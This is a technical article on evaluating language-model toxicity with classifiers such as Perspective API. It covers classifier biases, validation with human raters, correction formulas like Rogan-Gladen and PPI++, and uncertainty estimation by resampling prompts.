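F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil and the classifier flags 200, of which 50 are uncivil. Precision is 25%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 0.33. The classifier has made 150 false alarms and missed 50 uncivil tweets, which is four errors for every correct detection. That ratio is the same whenever F1 is one third. If a fifth of all tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give the same F1.

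The maximum over all thresholds was 0.33, so choosing a different one would not have helped. The human coders were looking for something other than toxicity as Jigsaw defines it, so the result doesn't show that Perspective is bad at detecting toxicity in that sense. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had people rate the civility of news and also concluded that toxicity models such as Perspective were inadequate for analysing it.

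Hartmann and colleagues criticize a 2023 paper, *Incivility is rising among American politicians on Twitter*, for measuring incivility with the toxicity score without acknowledging that the two differ. The score could rise because politicians swear more, even if they treat their opponents no differently. Hartmann and colleagues make the same objection to papers that use the toxicity score to measure the safety of language models.

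## Checking the classifier against human judgement

Perspective's scores match human judgement less closely on text from language models than on text from people. In a 2020 study by Gehman and colleagues, three of the researchers judged the toxicity of 100 web documents and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. On the web documents, their judgements agreed with Perspective 88% of the time and had a correlation of 0.83 with its scores. On GPT-2's texts, the agreement was 80% and the correlation 0.65.

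With so few texts, the drop in agreement could be chance, but the drop in correlation is probably real. The scores accounted for about 69% of the variation in human judgements of web documents and 42% for GPT-2's texts (the squares of the correlations). The percentages of agreement are hard to interpret without knowing the share of toxic texts in each sample, because when toxic text is rare, even a classifier that never flags anything agrees with people on most texts.

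*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used an OpenAI model and a small Gemma model as judges, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 and 0.72, respectively. The judges rated social media posts, so these results don't show how well they would rate generated text.

### Human ratings of detoxified models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared scores with human ratings on a larger scale at DeepMind. They started with a model of 1.4 billion parameters and used three methods to make it less toxic, alone and in combination:

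- They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a limit. With the strictest limit, 0.05, only 22% of the documents remained.
- They filtered the output with a second classifier. For each prompt, they drew up to four texts and kept the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring text if none did.
- They steered the model with PPLM while it was writing.

Combining the strictest training filter with the output filter reduced the toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective over 25 generations, from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic ones. The researchers doubted that differences between such low values were meaningful, so they had people rate the texts.

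A random sample of the detoxified models' output would have contained almost no high-scoring texts, so the researchers sorted the texts into four bands by the score of prompt and continuation together. They drew 35% of the sample from each of the two bands below 0.5 and 15% from each of the two above. They took 300 texts from each version of the model, a quarter of them generated from toxic prompts, and then weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling of high-scoring texts.

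At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure. The researchers discarded the "not sure" ratings, about 1% of the total, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average. Agreement among the raters on the unmodified model's texts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

People generally rated text from versions of the model with lower mean scores as less toxic, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts with scores above 0.75 to be harmless. These false positives included a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95). The most extreme case, the version that combined all three methods, rests on only three texts in the highest score band.

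Many false positives mentioned a minority group. Among texts that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unmodified model and 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. These shares can rise because other flagged texts, such as insults, became rarer, even if the filtered model didn't mention these groups more often. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and found 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

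### Why the mistakes remain

Detoxification is more effective at removing abuse that a classifier recognizes than harmless text that it flags by mistake. Insults resemble one another in vocabulary and tone, so a model trained on few of them produces few. In Welbl and colleagues' study, the harmless text flagged by mistake covered ordinary subjects such as beer and music, which the model continued to write about. Abuse that the classifier misses also survives, because the filter never removes it.

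The invented example below shows the effect on 10,000 texts from a model before and after detoxification.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts that the classifier flags | 400 | 20 |
| Toxic texts that it misses | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless texts that it flags | 95 | 60 |
| Harmless texts that it leaves unflagged | 9,405 | 9,820 |
| Toxic rate according to the classifier | 4.95% | 0.80% |
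| True toxic rate | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of flagged texts that are toxic | 81% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 17% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but its sensitivity falls from 80% to 17% after detoxification because most of the remaining toxic texts are the kind it misses. Its estimate of the toxic rate is almost right before detoxification and a third too low afterwards. The share of flags that are correct would fall even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, because false positives make up more of the flags when toxic text is rare. But at a true toxic rate of 1.2%, it would fall only to about half, compared with a quarter in the table.

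Welbl and colleagues' correlations only partly support this explanation. The table shows how closely the rankings of the texts by two classifiers' scores matched those by human ratings. The second classifier is the one that filtered the output.

| Version of the model | Correlation for Perspective | Correlation for the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training data filtered with Perspective (limit 0.05) | 0.30 | 0.54 |
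| Output filtered with the second classifier | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Filtering the training data with Perspective made Perspective's scores much less informative but hardly affected the second classifier's, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also predicts that filtering the output with the second classifier would hurt that classifier most, but its correlation with human judgement stayed about the same while Perspective's fell. Detoxification can therefore make a classifier's scores less informative even when a different classifier guided it, so using a different classifier for evaluation doesn't guarantee a sound result.

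### One tool to filter, label and grade

Developers and researchers often used Perspective at several stages of the same model's development. They removed training documents with high scores, used the scores as labels to train other classifiers and detoxification methods, and then graded the results with Perspective again, according to the review by Hartmann and colleagues. The review found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data.

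Suppose the classifier wrongly gives high scores to friendly posts by gay writers. Using it to filter the training data removes many of those posts, so the model learns less about how gay people write. If the model then avoids writing about gay people, its toxicity score improves. Scoring the model with the same classifier can't reveal the loss, because the classifier would have counted the missing text as toxic.

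Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data made their model worse at predicting text in general, but more so for sentences about actresses than about actors, and for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. If a developer kept lowering the toxicity score after the real insults were gone, the further drop might come mainly from the model avoiding certain people and dialects.

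Using the same classifier to select prompts and grade continuations is a milder form of circularity. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, takes prompts that RealToxicityPrompts classed as toxic based on their Perspective scores, then uses Perspective to grade the models' continuations. Every model gets the same prompts, so this doesn't directly reward a model for imitating the classifier's mistakes. But the test contains few prompts with the kinds of abuse that Perspective misses, and Perspective would also miss similar abuse in the continuations.

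A second classifier is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Welbl and colleagues avoided Perspective for their output filter, but they trained the replacement on Civil Comments, a dataset whose toxicity labels were released by researchers at Jigsaw, which develops Perspective. Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's labels. Human ratings of the final model's output are a more independent check, provided that the raters don't see the classifier scores.

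### Harmless text with high scores

Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to several sentences that only state the speaker's identity. Jigsaw's researchers published the high score for "I am a gay man" in 2018, and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists scores from August 2017 for similar sentences: 0.66 for "I am a gay woman", 0.77 for "I am a white woman" and 0.85 for "I am a black woman". These are single sentences from the service's first year, so their scores are weak evidence about later versions. But Welbl and colleagues' results for "gay" and "Muslim" suggest that the problem also affected scores for model output in 2021.

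Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06, although in African-American English the two sentences mean the same and neither is rude. They also trained their own classifiers on tweets. One of these wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

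Those percentages describe the researchers' classifier, not Perspective. Welbl and colleagues report that Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in white-aligned English. This gap alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because nobody rated the tweets by hand. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the dialect and Perspective's scores in a random sample of tweets, but correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 in two collections built for research on abusive language.

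Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training data. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in African-American English could offend anyone, counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.55 when the workers saw only the text and 0.44 when they were told the dialect. A classifier trained on labels from raters who weren't told the dialect will reproduce their misunderstandings.

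It is less clear how raters should treat dialect in text from a language model. Welbl and colleagues chose not to tell their raters about dialect. They argued that a language model has no identity and so can't safely use a slur that a group has reclaimed, but they accepted that this rule would be wrong for some applications.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test sentences, each clearly hateful or clearly not. The non-hateful ones include reclaimed slurs and counterspeech. In December 2020, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5, classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones.

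| Harmless sentences | Example | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hate | a complaint about a bad day | 98.0% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "We are a group of immigrants." | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | "I love immigrants." | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | a greeting among friends | 28.4% |
| Criticism that refers to hate speech | "You have to stop calling women disgusting." | 18.4% |
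| Criticism that quotes hate speech | "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% |
| Denial of a hateful statement | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 3.8% |

The researchers wrote these sentences to be difficult, so a classifier will make far fewer errors on typical text. The results are also for the identity attack score, and may differ for the toxicity score. But chatbots often have to explain why a phrase is offensive, and some of GPT-4's few high-scoring answers to everyday instructions were harmless texts about offensive words. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) attributes such errors to a failure to distinguish between using hateful words and mentioning them. A model that confronts prejudice could therefore get a higher toxicity score than one that changes the subject.

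### Abuse with low scores

Perspective made fewer errors on misspelled hate than on counterspeech in HateCheck. It recognized 88.7% of hateful sentences with swapped letters ("haet") and 68.2% of those with digits in place of letters. These results probably predate Perspective's byte-based model for English. Misspellings also matter less in text from language models, which rarely misspell words unless a user asks them to.

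Implicit hate, which insults a group without slurs or open hostility, is a greater problem. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited Perspective and four other moderation services with queries run in 2024. Half of the texts in each of their four data sets were hateful.

| Data set | Type of text | Harmless texts flagged by Perspective | Hateful texts missed by Perspective |
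|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | long comments by people | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain | short posts by people | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC | posts by people, often implicit | 21.8% | 55% |
| ToxiGen | machine-generated, implicit | 1.2% | 75.4% |

ToxiGen is the closest of the four to language model output, and Perspective missed three quarters of its hateful texts. The other services also missed many of them, with Amazon's missing 51.9%. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was still 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one, but most hateful texts fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of the implicit hate. A mean score would also reflect some of the difference between hateful and harmless texts.

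ToxiGen isn't typical of a chatbot's output either, because its subtle hate speech was deliberately generated with a model. But the result fits Perspective's poor agreement with the targeted groups in *ModelCitizens*, and both suggest that a low toxicity score is weak evidence that a model's answers are free of politely worded prejudice.

### German, Hindi and other languages

Perspective's scores for German text are too high. The scores fall when the text is translated into English, but that could be because the translation softens the wording. To test this, Nogara and colleagues also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. The German versions again scored higher than the English ones, so softer English wording can't explain the whole gap.

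The scores also suggest a technical fault. Ten values accounted for more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, while the scores for other countries were spread smoothly. Tweets without umlauts showed the same pattern, so umlauts were not the cause. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective would flag about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. This error could easily reverse the result of a comparison between a German and an English chatbot.

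For Hindi, classifiers score some insults too low and some harmless text too high. Hartmann and colleagues' review cites a finding from *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reports that "presstitute", an Indian insult for journalists, scored too low, while "Muslim" and "Hindu" raised the scores of harmless text. A test set translated from English would not reveal that the classifier misses local insults like "presstitute".

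Researchers measured most of these error rates on tweets, on comments, or on sentences they wrote for the purpose. Evaluators can use the rates to decide which kinds of text to examine, but not as a substitute for error rates measured on the output of the model under test.

### How to draw a validation sample

To validate a classifier, the evaluator has people rate texts that the model under test generated with the same prompts and sampling settings as in the main measurement. This works for any classifier, including a language model used as a judge.

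The sample has to include texts with low scores. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), researchers read some outputs that scored 0.7 or more and sorted them by type and severity. Reading only high-scoring texts can reveal false positives, but it can't show how much toxic text the classifier misses.

The evaluator can solve this problem by drawing a fixed number of texts from each score band and then weighting the results by each band's share of the output. The invented example below uses a threshold of 0.5 and Welbl and colleagues' division of 300 texts.

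| Score | Share of model's output | Texts read | Judged toxic | Estimated toxic texts per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 95% | 105 | 1 | 90 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3% | 105 | 21 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.5% | 45 | 18 | 60 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.5% | 45 | 36 | 40 |

After weighting, about 250 of every 10,000 texts are toxic and 100 of those score at least 0.5, so the sensitivity is 40%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 71%, because 54 of the 76 toxic texts in the sample reach that threshold.

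Even the 40% is very uncertain, because it depends heavily on the one toxic text in the lowest band. If the raters had found none there, the estimate would be 63%, and if they had found two, it would be 29%. Welbl and colleagues' division suits a study of false positives. An evaluator measuring sensitivity would do better to read many more low-scoring texts, which are also the least distressing to read. In this example, the evaluator might read 1,000 of them, of which about ten would be toxic.

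The evaluator should sort texts into bands by the score used in the main measurement. If that score covers only the generation, sorting by the score of the prompt and generation together puts some texts in the wrong bands. The evaluator can also estimate error rates for texts that mention minority groups, use a dialect or quote abuse by including extra texts of these kinds and weighting them correctly.

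### How to instruct the raters

Welbl and colleagues showed raters the prompt but asked them to judge only the continuation, taking the prompt into account. Their instructions include the example prompt "Poor people don't deserve to live in". The continuation "nice houses" is toxic here, although the words are harmless on their own, while "squalor" makes the sentence a defence of poor people.

Raters also need rules for borderline cases. Welbl and colleagues found that their own instructions left several open:

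- neutral reports of war or crime
- quotations of toxic text, including those that criticize it
- sarcasm and satire
- discriminatory political opinions
- rudeness towards hateful groups, such as Nazis
- sexual content that isn't hostile

The evaluator can decide these cases in advance and give an example of each. But if the aim is to learn how users would react, it is better to recruit raters from the intended audience and let them decide.

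Each text needs at least three raters, and more if the evaluator wants to compare groups of raters. Raters should work independently and see the texts in random order, without knowing the classifier's score or which model produced each text. A "not sure" option keeps them from guessing.

Rating toxic text can be distressing. In Welbl and colleagues' survey, 62% of raters said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language. The researchers limited texts with scores above 0.5 to 30% of the sample and let raters switch to other tasks or leave the study.

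### How to report agreement

The evaluator should report how well the raters agree with one another as well as how well the classifier agrees with them. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If 10% of all ratings are "toxic", two ratings picked at random differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If raters of the same text differ half as often, 9% of the time, alpha is 0.5. If half of all ratings are "toxic", chance disagreement is 50%, and an alpha of 0.5 means that raters differ 25% of the time. Since the same alpha can mean 91% or 75% agreement, a report should give alpha, the percentage agreement and the share of toxic ratings.

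Disagreement among raters also limits how closely any classifier can match their labels. To set a realistic standard, the evaluator can compare each rater's labels with the majority label of the other raters. If single raters match the majority 85% of the time, a classifier that matches it 83% of the time has little room to improve, while one that matches it only 65% of the time has much more.

The most useful figures are sensitivity, specificity and the share of flagged texts that people judge toxic, all with confidence intervals. A table of human judgements by score band shows whether the scores are calibrated. Researchers can also use the labelled sample to correct the estimated toxic rate. Each model in a comparison needs its own figures, as does a new version of a model after further safety training, because detoxification can change a classifier's error rates.

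Ready-made tests can supplement the sample. HateCheck covers English, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten other languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of these languages have no direct equivalent. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness. A classifier could pass every test and still misjudge a particular chatbot's text.

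## Correcting for classifier error and stating the uncertainty

The share of generations that a classifier flags rarely equals the share that people would call toxic. An evaluator can correct the flagged share using human labels for a sample of the texts. The corrected rate still needs an uncertainty interval, because other prompts or other labelled texts would have given a different result.

### The correction formula

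A classifier flags some toxic texts and, by mistake, some harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts it flags, and 1 − specificity is the share of harmless texts it flags, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

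and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen, who published it for screening tests in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way for disease surveys. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

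Suppose a classifier flags 3% of a model's generations and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The corrected rate then depends almost entirely on the specificity:

| Specificity | Flags per 10,000 harmless texts | Corrected toxic rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | 200 | 1.3% |
| 0.97 | 300 | 0% |
| 0.96 | 400 | −1.3% |

At a specificity of 0.97, false alarms alone would produce the 3%. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 would raise the second row's estimate only from 1.3% to 1.5%.

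A negative corrected rate usually means that the specificity estimate is too low, either by chance or because it came from a different kind of text. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a paper on antibody tests, replaces negative estimates with zero. That is reasonable for a single published figure, but an evaluator who averages results across many models should keep the negative values, because removing errors in only one direction makes the average too high.

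The formula also gives the direction of the error in an uncorrected rate. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the flagged rate equals the true rate when the true rate is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20) = 9.1%. The flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below 9.1% and too low when it is above. Most chat models produce toxic text far less than 9% of the time on ordinary prompts, so with these error rates their uncorrected figures would be too high.

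The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless texts. If it is zero, the classifier flags both kinds at the same rate and the formula is undefined. Dividing by a small value magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of five when J is 0.2.

### What the correction costs in precision

Suppose people rate 1,000 randomly chosen generations and find 10 toxic. The classifier flags 8 of those 10 and 20 of the 990 harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. It then flags 3% of another 10,000 generations, so the corrected rate is 1.3%. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for such an estimate:

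variance ≈ [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² · *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *r*² · *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *f* is the flagged rate among *n* texts, *r* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ toxic texts, and *b* the specificity measured on *m*₀ harmless ones. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. In the example it is 0.64 percentage points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about zero to 2.5%. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so scoring a million texts instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

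Counting the toxic texts in the human labels directly gives a more precise estimate than the formula does. Ten toxic texts in 1,000 is 1.0%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is more precise than a direct count of the same labels only if the classifier is accurate enough for the toxic rate in question. At a true rate of 1.3% and a sensitivity of 0.80, the specificity would have to exceed about 99.4%. They also tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, although the best came close.

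A third method, PPI++ (short for prediction-powered inference), uses the classifier only to adjust the human count. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

estimate = toxic share of labelled texts + λ × (flagged share of all other texts − flagged share of labelled texts)

The weight λ is close to zero for a poor classifier and grows as the classifier improves. In the example, the classifier flagged 2.8% of the labelled texts and 3.0% of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly less toxic text than the others. With λ at about 0.26, the estimate rises from 1.0% to 1.05%.

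| Method | Estimated toxic rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 3.0% | 0.17 points |
| Correction formula | 1.3% | 0.64 points |
| Human labels only | 1.0% | 0.31 points |
| Human labels adjusted by PPI++ | 1.05% | 0.28 points |

The uncorrected share has the smallest standard error but is the furthest from the other estimates, which is possible because a standard error doesn't include bias. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, an ordinary 95% interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate. PPI++ lowers the standard error by about as much as 250 more human labels would, so for a single model that rarely produces toxic text, a classifier adds little to a random sample of human labels. It helps more if researchers also use its scores to choose which texts people read, as in a sample drawn by score band.

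### Reusing error rates for another model

The correction formula seems to need fewer labels than PPI++ when evaluating several models. PPI++ needs labels for each model's own texts, whereas with the formula an evaluator could measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity once and apply them to every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the models differ in how often they produce toxic text, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same across models.

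Detoxification can change the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. For the invented detoxified model in the previous section, the classifier flagged 0.8% of texts while the true toxic rate was 1.2%. Putting the sensitivity and specificity from before detoxification (80% and 99%) into the formula gives (0.008 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.79 = −0.25%. The evaluator would report this as zero, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 0.8%.

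Fiedler found a similar failure in real data on two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the formula magnified the difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

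Fiedler recommends reporting the classifier's Youden's J for each model, and the difference between the models, with intervals. A difference clearly above or below zero shows that the classifier's error rates differ between the models. A difference near zero is weaker evidence that the error rates are the same. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the interval included zero, but correcting both models with the same error rates still produced a gap between two almost equally accurate models.

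### Calibrating on one collection and extrapolating to another

The correction formula needs a threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. Wu and Resnick's *Calibrate-Extrapolate* uses the whole range of scores. In the first phase, the researcher has people label a sample of texts from one collection and fits a calibration curve, which gives the probability that a text with a given score is toxic. The curve can be a logistic regression with the score as its only input. The researcher then uses the curve to convert every score in the collection to a probability and averages the probabilities.

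The labelled sample used for calibration can contain extra high-scoring texts, because choosing texts by score doesn't change what share of the texts at a given score is toxic. In a simulated collection where 20% of the texts were toxic, the mean score was 39.7% before calibration and 20.4% after.

In the second phase, the researcher estimates the toxic rate of a new collection without new labels, which requires assuming that something has stayed the same. There are two candidates:

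- **A stable calibration curve.** A text that scores 0.7 is as likely to be toxic in the new collection as in the old one.
- **Stable score distributions.** Toxic texts have the same spread of scores as before, and so do harmless texts. Only the proportions of the two have changed.

The correction formula is a simple case of the second assumption, because sensitivity and specificity summarize the two distributions at one threshold.

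The two assumptions can give very different answers. Suppose that 5% of an old model's texts are toxic and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. It flags 5.9% of the texts, and 67.8% of the flagged texts and 1.1% of the others are toxic. If the classifier flags 3% of a new model's texts, the estimated toxic rate is 0.03 × 67.8% + 0.97 × 1.1% = 3.1% assuming those two percentages are stable, but 1.3% assuming sensitivity and specificity are stable. Under the first assumption, the estimate can only range from 1.1%, if the classifier flags nothing, to 67.8%, if it flags everything.

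Either assumption can fail for a new language model. The calibration curve shifts if the new model writes the same kinds of text as the old one but is toxic less often, because a larger share of the texts at every score is then non-toxic. The score distributions shift if the new model writes different kinds of text, for example if its insults are politer or it discusses hate speech more often. Safety training can cause both changes at once, as Welbl and colleagues' detoxified models suggest, and then neither assumption holds.

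A wrong assumption about what stays stable causes less error when the classifier is better. Wu and Resnick simulated a new collection that was 60% toxic and in which only the score distributions were stable. Wrongly assuming a stable calibration curve gave an estimate of 52.6% with a strong classifier and 23.9% with a weak one. In the reverse case, where only the curve was stable, the true rate was 33.4%, and wrongly assuming stable distributions gave an estimate of 98% with a weak classifier.

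They suggest calibrating two classifiers on the same labelled texts, then estimating the new toxic rate with each classifier under each assumption. The assumption that makes the two estimates agree is more plausible. This check is weaker for toxicity because many classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's labels. Labelling some of the new model's texts is safer.

Wu and Resnick applied the method to comments on news stories in 2022, scored with Perspective. They had crowd workers label about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, with five workers per comment, and extrapolated from these labels to each week of 2022. They estimate that 12.93% of the comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. They took equal numbers of comments about each story from the three platforms, so the differences aren't due to one platform attracting more comments on divisive stories.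 The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did, and towards the end of 2022 it changed whether Twitter/X or Reddit appeared more toxic.

### Tests that allow for an imperfect judge

An operator may only need to know whether a model's toxic rate is below some limit, such as 2%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from an automatic judge. With the numbers from the earlier example, it works as follows:

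1. Estimate the judge's error rates from the 1,000 human labels. It flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones.
2. Calculate what share it would flag if the toxic rate were exactly at the limit: 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.02 = 3.6%.
3. Subtract a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, which keeps the risk of passing a model at the limit to about 5%. The standard error includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The margin is 0.9 points, so the cut-off is 2.7%.
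4. Pass the model if the judge flags less than 2.7% of the large set.

The judge flagged 3.0% of the model's outputs, so the model fails, even though its corrected toxic rate is only 1.3%. If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the smaller margin would raise the cut-off to 3.3% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap", and they found it in all their experiments.

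The test assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Feng and colleagues present the 5% limit on false passes as a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the samples grow, including the sample of toxic texts that people have rated. With ten such texts, the 5% limit is a rough figure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare and suggest exact methods for that case.

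They also derive when the combined test is more likely to pass a safe model than a test that uses only the human labels. The judge in the example is not accurate enough for that. If the true toxic rate were 2%, a sample of 1,000 texts would contain ten or fewer toxic ones only about 1% of the time, so the human labels alone are enough to pass the model, while the combined test fails it.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate instead of testing it against a limit. They look for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that best explains the human and automatic labels together, with sensitivity and false alarm rate restricted to ranges calculated from the human labels. For a judge that flagged 8 of 10 toxic texts, the sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 60% and 88%. This restriction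 keeps a few unusual labels from distorting the estimate much, but biases it if the true value is outside the range. When failures are rare, a wrong range for the false alarm rate biases the estimate far more than a wrong range for the sensitivity, by a factor of 99 if 1% of texts are toxic.

Both groups tested their methods on Jigsaw's toxic comments, but they estimated how often a small language model misclassified the comments, not how often a model wrote toxic text. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the rate of false passes stayed around the intended 5%, and the combined test outperformed human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on prediction-powered inference often did even better. Shen and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, and by up to about 23% when they also grouped the comments by the judge's confidence.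 A 9% reduction has about the same effect as adding 10% more human labels.

In the experiment closest to a toxicity measurement, Shen and colleagues estimated the share of unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, using the safety data set SafeRLHF. Grouping by confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce.

### Why prompts are the unit to resample

The calculations so far treat every text as an independent draw. Generations from the same prompt are not independent, since a prompt that leads to one insult will probably lead to others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the scores into two parts. One is the variance between prompts, which describes how much their average scores differ. The other is the variance within prompts, which describes how much the generations for one prompt differ. With *M* prompts and *N*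 generations for each,

standard error = √[(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / *N*) / *M*]

For 1,000 prompts with 25 generations each, a between-prompt variance of 0.02 and a within-prompt variance of 0.03, the standard error is √[(0.02 + 0.03/25) / 1,000] = 0.0046. Treating all 25,000 generations as independent would give √(0.05 / 25,000) = 0.0014, which would make the confidence interval less than a third as wide as it should be.

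More generations per prompt reduce only the second part of the variance. Even with infinitely many, the standard error would be 0.0045. The same 25,000 generations are more informative when they cover more prompts:

| Prompts | Generations per prompt | Standard error of the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 250 | 0.0142 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.0046 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.0023 |
| 25,000 | 1 | 0.0014 |

This is a reason to use one generation per prompt when estimating expected toxicity or the toxic rate. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability still require *k* generations per prompt.

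These standard errors treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population, such as everything users might ask. If the evaluator cares only about these 1,000 prompts, the between-prompt variance no longer counts and the standard error is 0.0011. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between prompts by turning a 60% tendency into a certainty.

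For a plain mean, the formula is enough. For other statistics, the evaluator can use the bootstrap, which Gehman and colleagues applied to single texts, but redraw whole prompts:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Keep all 25 scores of every prompt drawn and calculate the statistic.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

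When the evaluator redraws prompts, each prompt's 25 scores have to stay together. Redrawing the scores within each prompt as well would often leave out the highest one and make expected maximum toxicity too low. If the test set has a fixed number of prompts in each score range, the evaluator should redraw within each range and apply the same weights every time. If it contains the same prompt in several languages, the evaluator should draw all the versions together. In Miller's data, taking such groups into account nearly doubled the standard error for a set of translated mathematics questions and tripled it for a set of reading questions.

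The bootstrap can also combine the uncertainty from the sampled prompts with that from the human-labelled texts. In each round, the evaluator resamples both, recalculates sensitivity and specificity, and applies the correction. Fiedler uses this procedure throughout because it doesn't need a separate formula for each design.

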